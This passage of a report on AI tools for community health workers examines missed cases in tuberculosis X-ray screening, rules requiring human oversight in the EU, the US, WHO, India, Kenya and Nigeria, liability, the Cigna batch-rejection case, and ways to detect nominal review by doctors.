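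The group, however, considered the software unable to detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis. If the software replaces the human reader, a person with a tumour could get a low score and go home. A doctor who looked at the X-ray might have noticed the tumour.

WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline on tuberculosis and comorbidities. In June 2025 it approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a reprint of the announcement. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, so the feverish boy would not be eligible. People who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before starting treatment, but people who screen negative have no equivalent safeguard.

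Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have tuberculosis. The software catches 90% of those who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 70% of those who do not (its specificity).

| | Tuberculosis | No tuberculosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a laboratory test | 90 | 2,970 | 3,060 |
| Cleared | 10 | 6,930 | 6,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 700 people cleared by a low score has tuberculosis, but finding the ten missed cases would be very hard. A doctor who spent two minutes on each cleared X-ray would need 231 hours, almost as long as it would take to read all of the ASHAs' records. If she read a random 5% of the X-rays, her sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten.

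A medical officer might also see nothing wrong with an X-ray that the AI tool marked as normal. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* found that, across 17 national surveys, an average of 83% of people with confirmed tuberculosis had an abnormal X-ray. A second look at the same image would probably not help most of the others, who would need a different test.

### How many cases the software misses

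In the field, the software has sometimes performed worse than in this example. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from five community screening studies in South Africa. It compared 0-to-100 scores from a product called CAD4TB with laboratory results for 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without it. Catching 90% of cases required a threshold of 5, which wrongly flagged 55% of the people without the disease. The manufacturer's threshold of 50 wrongly flagged only 10% but missed 38% of cases.

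The researchers then estimated the results of screening 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis. The laboratory test, Xpert Ultra, detects the bacterium's genetic material in sputum, but it misses some cases too.

| Per 10,000 people screened | Laboratory test for everyone | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 24 | Threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 10,000 | 5,545 | 2,987 | 1,082 |
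| Cases found | 65 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| Cases the software cleared | none | 10 | 24 | 38 |
| Cases the laboratory test missed | 35 | 31 | 26 | 22 |
| People wrongly diagnosed | 198 | 109 | 58 | 20 |
| Cost per case found | $4,698 | $3,745 | $2,940 | $2,207 |

At a threshold of 5, the software misses ten cases. Testing everyone would find only six of them, because the laboratory test would also miss about four. Finding those six would cost about $14,000 per case, and another 89 people would receive a wrong diagnosis. A programme with a fixed budget could reasonably prefer to screen more people with the software. But the estimates leave out the people whom untreated patients go on to infect, so they understate the harm from each missed case.

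Doctors would not have read the X-rays clearly better than the software did. When expert readers flagged every X-ray with any abnormality, they caught 86% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flagged 50% of people without the disease. At about the same sensitivity, the software wrongly flagged 46%.

The software was less accurate for people with HIV, people over 55, people who had had tuberculosis before and people without symptoms. Scott and colleagues point out that older people and people with HIV are more likely to die of the disease, so a programme that monitors only its overall miss rate could overlook a serious problem. However, at a threshold of 5, the software caught all 44 people whom the researchers classed as probably infectious. One of their criteria was a cavity on the X-ray, which may have made these people easier for the software to detect.

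Many of the South African participants had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray, which probably made false alarms more common than in a general population. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Uganda that screened anyone aged 15 or over who came to its tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs. The software, qXR, gives scores from 0 to 1, and for most of the study the researchers requested sputum from people who scored above 0.1.

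Of the 52,835 people screened, 43,886 (83%) scored below 0.1. Nobody tested their sputum, so the number of cases among them is unknown. Sung and colleagues mainly assumed that 0.1% of them had the disease, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone. That would mean about 44 missed cases, compared with the 382 the study found, so they estimated that the software caught 90% of cases. If the rate was 0.3%, the estimate for the whole country, the software would have missed about 132 cases and caught only about 75%.

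The lower rate seems more likely, because people with near-normal X-rays should have less tuberculosis than the country as a whole. A programme could check by testing a random sample of the people it clears. In a sample of 3,000, it would expect about three positive results at the lower rate and nine at the higher one. Those numbers are too small to measure the miss rate precisely, but a much higher count would be a useful warning that the software was missing many more cases than expected.

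### The threshold depends on the laboratory

A programme cannot follow up more people than its laboratory can test. In Tondo, Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières screened up to 87 people a day for tuberculosis from a truck with an X-ray machine, but the laboratory could take only about 30 samples a day from people flagged by the CAD4TB software. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose the software's threshold.

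The team first set the threshold at 25, which sent about as many people for testing as the radiologists had. After two weeks this proved too many for the laboratory, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, it found that only 1.5% of people who scored between 28 and 31 had tested positive, and raised the threshold to 32. On the data up to then, a threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 cases found among people who scored 28 or more. The manufacturer's threshold of 60 would have missed 88.

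These are minimum figures, because people who scored below 28 and had no symptoms usually gave no sputum. The data can show how many more cases the programme missed by raising the threshold from 28, but not how many it was already missing.

Some staff were uneasy about low scores. One had seen X-rays that the software rated as negative although "we can clearly see that there is something there". Another was glad that a radiologist could overrule the software and send the patient for a test anyway. Staff also accepted that any screening method would miss some people, and expected those with tuberculosis to come back if their symptoms persisted. Some may not come back, because people often move away from the district, and a 2016 survey found that 26% of people with tuberculosis in the country had no symptoms.

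Cheaper and easier laboratory tests would allow lower thresholds. The second edition of WHO's diagnosis guideline recommends tests that can be run close to the patient, tongue swabs for people who cannot produce sputum, and, where money is very short, testing several people's sputum together. Spending money on these methods may help find more missed cases than paying doctors to re-read the X-rays.

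Tuberculosis screening is an easier problem than most of a community health worker's job, because the X-ray does not depend on the worker asking the right question and a laboratory test can later show whether the software was right. If a worker miscounts the breathing rate of a child with a cough and the tool clears the child as a result, no later test would reveal the mistake.

### Choosing which cases to check

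The Ugandan study is also strong evidence that choosing whom to check can work much better than checking at random. Of the people who scored 0.9 or higher and had a test result, 24% had tuberculosis. Testing people at random would have found it in less than 1%, if the software missed as few cases as Sung and colleagues mainly assumed. The highest scorers accounted for 16% of the tests but 71% of the cases found.

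The same score can mean different risks depending on a person's age and sex. A man under 40 had about a 2% chance of a positive test at a score of 0.47, while a woman of 40 or over reached that risk only at 0.89. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised the share of cases caught from 75% to 77% with the same number of false alarms. The gain is small, but the change takes almost nothing to implement.

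Disagreement between two checks can also show which patients to check again. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, a 2026 review, describes a mobile screening programme in Nigeria where laboratory testing had found 174 cases. Staff followed up people who had tested negative in the laboratory but had a score of 80 or more out of 100 from the X-ray software, and found another 11 cases.

Targeting is likely to help less with written records than with X-rays. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, diagnostic errors were only about twice as common in visits that AI Consult had rated red as in those it had rated green, a far smaller difference than that between high and low X-ray scores. Lung disease is often visible on an X-ray, but a written record may give no sign that a question went unasked.

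Supervisors of community health workers could use help deciding which records and workers to check. Last Mile Health describes them as stretched thin, with no up-to-date view of which workers need support. It proposes that AI could flag odd data and identify those workers. Eventually, it wants to focus human oversight "where it matters most", once there is enough evidence to do so safely. It does not yet offer a comparison between supervisors who use such flags and those who pick records or workers at random.

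The chatbot for supervisors in Zanzibar runs on WhatsApp and looks for changes in the monthly health data. If diarrhoea cases rise, for example, it offers to explain possible causes and prepares an agenda, talking points and the relevant protocols for the supervisor's next meeting with her community health workers. According to D-tree's *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar*, all the supervisors in the pilot felt fully prepared for their meetings, and 95% felt more confident about answering questions accurately. D-tree has not yet reported whether their answers were more accurate or whether patients benefited.

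The chatbot could save supervisors a lot of preparation, but it searches for disease trends, not workers' mistakes. If the records are wrong, a supervisor may focus on the wrong problem. Diarrhoea was far more common in the forms that Tanzanian workers made up for a study by Birnbaum and colleagues than in real interviews, so a sudden rise in reported diarrhoea could mean an outbreak or a worker who has stopped making her visits. The supervisor should find out which workers' records account for the rise, and perhaps phone a few families, before she decides to use the meeting to discuss handwashing.

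Targeted review also leaves the cases that the software classifies as safe almost entirely unchecked. Ramjee and colleagues openly chose this when they sent ANMs only the questions that ASHABot could not answer.

Suppose software flags 700 of the 7,000 ASHA records, and those 700 contain half of the month's 140 errors. If the medical officer spends all her time on flagged records, she finds about 19 errors a month, compared with fewer than four from a random sample. But she never sees the 70 errors in the other 6,300 records. If her corrections are the only feedback the software's developers get, they will not learn about those errors either.

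She could set aside 75 of her 375 readings for a random sample of the unflagged records. She would then miss about four of the 19 errors she would otherwise catch, and the sample would usually contain one error or none. Over a year it would include about ten errors, of which she would notice five. She would learn only slowly what the software misses, and the sample would still not reveal the questions that nobody asked. To find those, she would have to use some of the time to phone or visit families whose records had raised no concern.

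## Rules that require human oversight, and when oversight is nominal

Many laws and official guidelines now call for a human to oversee AI in health care. Most cover the reviewer's training, information or authority, but none of those described below sets a minimum time for a review. A medical officer responsible for 7,000 records a month is more likely to lack time than training, information or authority.

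### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU law before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing's note *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says this group includes most AI diagnostic and decision-support software. The EU postponed these rules in 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act would not normally apply to a chatbot used only in Rajasthan or a hotline in Kano, but it is a useful standard for judging weaker rules.

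The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that makes the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions.

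A court might one day read "support" to include enough time. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 links the number of reviewers to the number of cases, and Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The Act does not require a second person to verify a decision about a child's treatment. Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

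The requirement on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is also weaker than it looks, because it asks only that overseers can stay aware of the bias and offers no evidence that awareness is enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in using AI critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 ignores the tendency of accurate systems to make people less watchful, which is a little unfair because Article 14 does name automation bias.

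Some organisations may do even less than the Act requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who the overseer is, but not whether she has the training, authority or time to do the job.

### The FDA's exemption

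In the United States, a human reviewer can take software out of medical device regulation altogether. The exemption that Akido appears to rely on for ScopeAI has four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
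- It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace it.
- It lets her review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what information the software needs, how they developed and tested it, and on what data. The output should also show the clinician what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. This is one of the few official recommendations that could help with omitted findings. A tool that followed it would show the feverish boy's doctor that nobody had asked about convulsions, unless the ASHA or the software had filled the gap with a false "no".

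The FDA considers time only in terms of how urgent a decision is. Software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as a tool that raises an alarm about sepsis or stroke, remains a regulated device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. The bigger gap is that the FDA does not consider workload. A doctor with 200 routine records to approve before she goes home also lacks time for review, even though none of the decisions is urgent.

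A third firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA gives too much weight to automation bias and cites only one source for it, from 2004. That is weak support, but newer evidence such as the Pakistani trial backs the FDA's concern and suggests that it applies even when doctors are not in a hurry.

Companies do not have to prove in advance that clinicians really review the advice. In the transcript of an online FDA briefing for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that tools based on language models can qualify. When asked what tests would show adequate independent review, he said the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask for test results if it had doubts about a product.

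The FDA's definition of a health professional could be a problem for Akido. It covers people licensed, registered or certified to provide care, which may exclude an outreach worker with no medical training. Akido could answer that only the doctor receives the diagnoses and prescriptions, but by then the worker has already asked the questions the software chose, and the doctor can't easily review the ones it left out.

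### WHO, India, Kenya and Nigeria

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text. WHO warns that automation bias may lead professionals and patients to overlook errors or hand over decisions improperly, according to CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. WHO wants humans to stay in control of medical decisions and recommends training for health workers. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* notes that WHO also asks governments to regulate every such model used in health care, whatever its risk or benefit. WHO also asks them to require independent audits after a large-scale release. The guidance is not binding and sets no limit on a reviewer's caseload.

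India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines (2020) allow AI to help a doctor with diagnosis and treatment, but not to counsel patients or prescribe. The doctor must give the final advice or prescription herself. The guidelines also cover consultations in which a health worker is with the patient and the doctor is elsewhere. If the doctor needs a physical examination to decide, she should not proceed until the patient can have one in person.

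That gives a remote doctor firm grounds to refuse to approve an incomplete record. It helps ASHABot's users less, because the bot advises the ASHA, who then counsels the family, and the health ministry wrote the guidelines before such chatbots existed.

Kenya's Data Protection Act (2019) and Nigeria's (2023) protect people from significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with some exceptions. A Kenyan can ask the organisation to reconsider such a decision, and a Nigerian can ask for a human to intervene. These rights would help a patient turned away by software alone, but they may not help once a health worker has tapped "accept", because the decision is then arguably no longer solely automated. Neither Act specifies how closely the health worker must review the software's output before accepting it.

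| Rule | Time | Training | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No minimum | Required | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | To override or stop the system |
| FDA exemption | Excludes urgent decisions, ignores workload | A recognised health professional | The basis for the advice and any gaps in the data | To make the final decision |
| WHO guidance | No minimum | Recommended | General openness about the model | Humans stay in control |
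| India's telemedicine guidelines | No minimum | In telemedicine, not in AI | Enough to treat the patient, with an examination if needed | Only the doctor may prescribe |
| Kenya's and Nigeria's data laws | None | None | None | A human can reconsider some decisions |

### The case against relying on a reviewer

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as the Kenyan and Nigerian laws do. Others stress that a human must keep the final say, and the most ambitious require "meaningful" oversight.

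Green finds problems with each kind of oversight rule. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Giving people the final say helps only if they can tell good advice from bad, and in experiments they often can't. Requirements for meaningful oversight usually depend on training or explanations, and he finds little evidence that these solve the problem. An explanation can even make people trust a wrong answer more.

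He concludes from this that if people cannot do the job, a rule requiring them to do it gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable, because a human will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

Green would keep people involved, but before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the proposal. A health department that wanted doctors to sign off on AI-written visit records would have to test whether its own doctors catch errors in such records under their real workload, before the first patient is affected.

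In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the technology and the company behind it are protected.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control-room light led the operators to think the valve was shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. The feverish boy's doctor is in a similar position if she reads "no convulsions". She may take the entry as proof that somebody asked the mother, but it shows only that a person or software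 filled in the box.

Community health workers are even easier to blame than doctors. Even if the software wrote the false "no", the record carries the ASHA's name, and she has the least power of anyone involved to defend herself. Some ANMs who ignored ASHABot's questions feared being held accountable in this way.

Neither argument fits health care perfectly. Green wrote about government agencies, whose staff may have little information about a case beyond what the algorithm uses, while a doctor has her own training and can sometimes see the patient. Google's experiment also found that doctors with a transcript consistently corrected invented details, so it is too broad to conclude that people cannot oversee AI. The accidents Elish describes show that operators can be blamed for a system's failures, but a handful of famous disasters cannot show how often this happens.

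Defenders of named reviewers can also reply, with good reason, that catching errors is only part of the reviewer's job. A mother cannot question a language model about why it sent her son home, but she can question a doctor, complain to the doctor's employer or a medical council, and ask another doctor to look again. A doctor who knows she may have to explain a decision has a reason to take care. Without a named reviewer, the clinic and the vendor may blame each other.

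This is a strong argument for making someone answerable, but not necessarily the person who clicked "approve". If the clinic gave the doctor two seconds per record, the manager who set that workload should answer for it. Resolving a complaint also requires someone to reconstruct what happened, so the clinic would need to keep the recording or transcript, the AI's first draft, the doctor's changes and a record of how long she had the case open. The EU's rule on logs partly meets this need, although six months may be too short for a family that takes a year to find out what went wrong.

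### Who is liable for an AI-drafted plan

In most legal systems, a medical officer who approves an AI-drafted plan is responsible for it much as if she had written it. A patient who sues her usually has to show that she did worse than a reasonably competent doctor would, and that this caused the harm. Courts have decided very few cases about AI-drafted plans, so it is uncertain how they will apply this test.

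*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen, 2019) explains that under US law, a doctor who follows standard practice is fairly safe from liability even if the AI recommended something better, while one who follows unusual AI advice risks liability if the outcome is bad. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange advice, but discourages doctors from following the software when it is right and usual practice is wrong.

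Suppose a medical officer approves home care for the feverish boy, and he becomes seriously ill. If the record showed 52 breaths a minute and a cough, she overlooked a sign of pneumonia, and the family would have a strong case. If it showed 48 breaths a minute and no danger signs, many competent doctors would have approved the same plan. The family would then have to argue that she should have asked for more information or insisted on an examination.

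The doctor's employer may be liable as well. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, and a clinic can also be negligent if it sets up a review that nobody could do properly. A family might find it easier to prove that one doctor had 7,000 records to approve than that she should have doubted the record in their case.

It is harder to hold the software's maker liable. A patient may have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, even though a person also approved the plan. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will make this easier for products sold there. It treats software as a product and allows a court to presume a defect if the patient would find it excessively difficult to produce the technical evidence. WHO's guidance also discusses funds that would compensate injured patients without proof of fault.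 Such a fund would suit cases like the boy's, where a mother's silence, a miscount and a tidy record all contributed.

Many patients of community health workers have fewer options in practice. In India, people often take medical negligence claims to consumer courts, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that consumer law does not cover care that a hospital provides free to everyone. A family treated at a free public health centre would have to bring an ordinary civil case or complain to the state medical council. Few families in a village like Mani Devi's, or in a Californian encampment, could afford a long lawsuit, so the threat of being sued may do little to make reviewers more careful.

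### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-documented example of nominal review comes from health insurance. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, signed such rejections in batches without opening the patients' files (*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*). Cigna's software had selected these claims because the test or procedure was not on the company's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis.

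Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to reject 50 claims at a time.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It described the software as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for routine claims, and said patients had already received their care. The case does differ from a clinic's in ways that matter. The Cigna doctors' mistakes cost patients money, while a medical officer's mistakes could lead to a child's death. Cigna also saved money on every rejection, and a clinic has no such motive to approve a bad treatment plan.

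The case is still a warning, because a doctor had signed off on every rejection. An inspector who checked only for a doctor's signature would have found nothing wrong. The right to appeal did not correct many mistakes either, since Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to use it, according to ProPublica. Patients who receive a bill at least know that something has happened, but a mother whose son is sent home with advice for a cold may never find out that a doctor was supposed to check it.

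Even a well-intentioned medical officer could easily end up reviewing records at Cigna's speed. With one four-hour afternoon a month to sign off on 7,000 ASHA records, she would have about two seconds for each.

### Signs of nominal review

A health programme could look for nominal review in five ways, but any of them can mislead if used alone.

**Time per record** is the easiest measure to collect, because most software already logs it. It works best for proving that a review did not happen. A 300-word note takes over a minute to read at a normal pace, so a doctor who approves 50 of them in ten minutes has not read them all. Longer times are much weaker evidence that a review happened, since the doctor may have left the record open while seeing another patient. Averages can also hide rushed approvals, because a doctor who spends 20 minutes on each of five difficult cases and one second on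 each of 95 others averages about a minute per case. The programme should look at the whole spread of times, especially approvals that arrive in bursts.

**The override rate** is the share of AI plans that the doctor changes. A very low rate is ambiguous, as it would be for ScopeAI, but a rate that looks reasonable can also come from a doctor who cannot spot errors. In the invented example below, two doctors each change 50 of 1,000 plans.

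| 1,000 AI plans, 50 of them wrong | Careful doctor | Doctor who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans changed | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Sound plans changed | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two doctors apart. Setting a target would make this worse, because a doctor who falls short can reach it by rewording some advice. The programme should compare how often each doctor changes wrong plans with how often they change sound ones. For the careful doctor those figures are 80% and about 1%, and for the other doctor both are 5%.

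Planted errors make that comparison possible, because the programme knows which plans are wrong. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays. A clinic would have to ensure that no planted error could reach a patient, for example by using copies of old records. It would also need a fair number of planted errors to estimate a doctor's detection rate precisely. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

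The results may still overstate how many errors a reviewer catches in her ordinary work if errors are more common in the test. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, or take more care if they know they are being tested. This method cannot measure omitted findings. To measure those, a programme needs to have someone re-examine patients or to send in actors posing as patients.

**Access to the patient** matters most for those omitted findings. A phone number on the screen is not enough if the doctor has no time to ring it or the family shares a phone with neighbours. A better measure is how often reviewers contact the worker or the family, and how often this changes the plan. Frequent calls can also be a bad sign, because the records may be so poor that the doctor has to repeat the interview. Even when the doctor calls, the boy's mother may give the same answer she gave the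 ASHA if she still thinks the fit was nothing.

**The power to stop the tool** is the hardest sign to measure. The EU requires a way to halt the system, but a supervisor may be afraid to use it if her manager has promised the ministry a full rollout by a set date. She may also hesitate if the workers have nothing to use instead. A programme could ask who last stopped the tool or withdrew some of its advice, how long it took, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody ever has, it may be because the tool has caused no serious problems. A drill, in which a supervisor reports a made-up fault and the programme times the response, would show whether supervisors can actually get the tool stopped.

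Almost any programme can afford to start with time logs and drills. If the logs show that doctors did not have time to read the records, testing their judgement is of little use until they have more time.

### Who governs the tools

Someone outside the project also needs to be able to ask for these figures, and in many countries it is unclear who could. For *Governance, scale, and integration*, O'Donovan, Ballard and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 nongovernmental organisations that run community health worker programmes in 18 countries. Nate Miller, a co-author, reports in his newsletter that 61% were piloting AI tools, but only one organisation described meaningful integration into a national health system.

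No project belonged entirely to a government. Governments co-led 22% of the projects and had approved another 48%, which charities or companies led. They had no involvement in 19%, so a patient or worker with a complaint about one of those might have no public body to take it to.

About 57% of the organisations rated their own AI capacity as solid, but nearly two thirds thought the health system they worked in was unready or only minimally ready. This matters for oversight because a child who is correctly referred by a tool may still go untreated if the clinic has no doctor. Miller adds that such failures often go unnoticed because projects count launching a pilot as a success and do not measure whether patients got better.

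He separately mapped 38 AI programmes for community health workers in 27 countries. For 66% of them, he found either no published evidence or only the organisations' own reports. About 22 of the programmes (58%) used tools based on language models, and no randomised trial had evaluated any of those tools.

O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that governments own and govern AI tools as public infrastructure, instead of receiving them as donors' projects. They also call for shared learning systems, so that organisations can learn from each other's pilots, and for investment in the workforce and data systems that AI tools depend on.

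Shared learning would be especially useful for planted-error tests. A single district has too few reviewers to learn much, but 20 districts using the same test records could find out which errors doctors usually miss. Workforce investment would have to include supervisors, because more health workers with AI tools will produce more records for the same number of doctors to check.

A ministry that owns the tool, employs the doctors and counts their reviews has good reason to report that everything is working. Green's demand for evidence and public scrutiny before adoption should therefore apply to a ministry's tool as much as to a company's, and an independent body should be able to see the time logs and test results.
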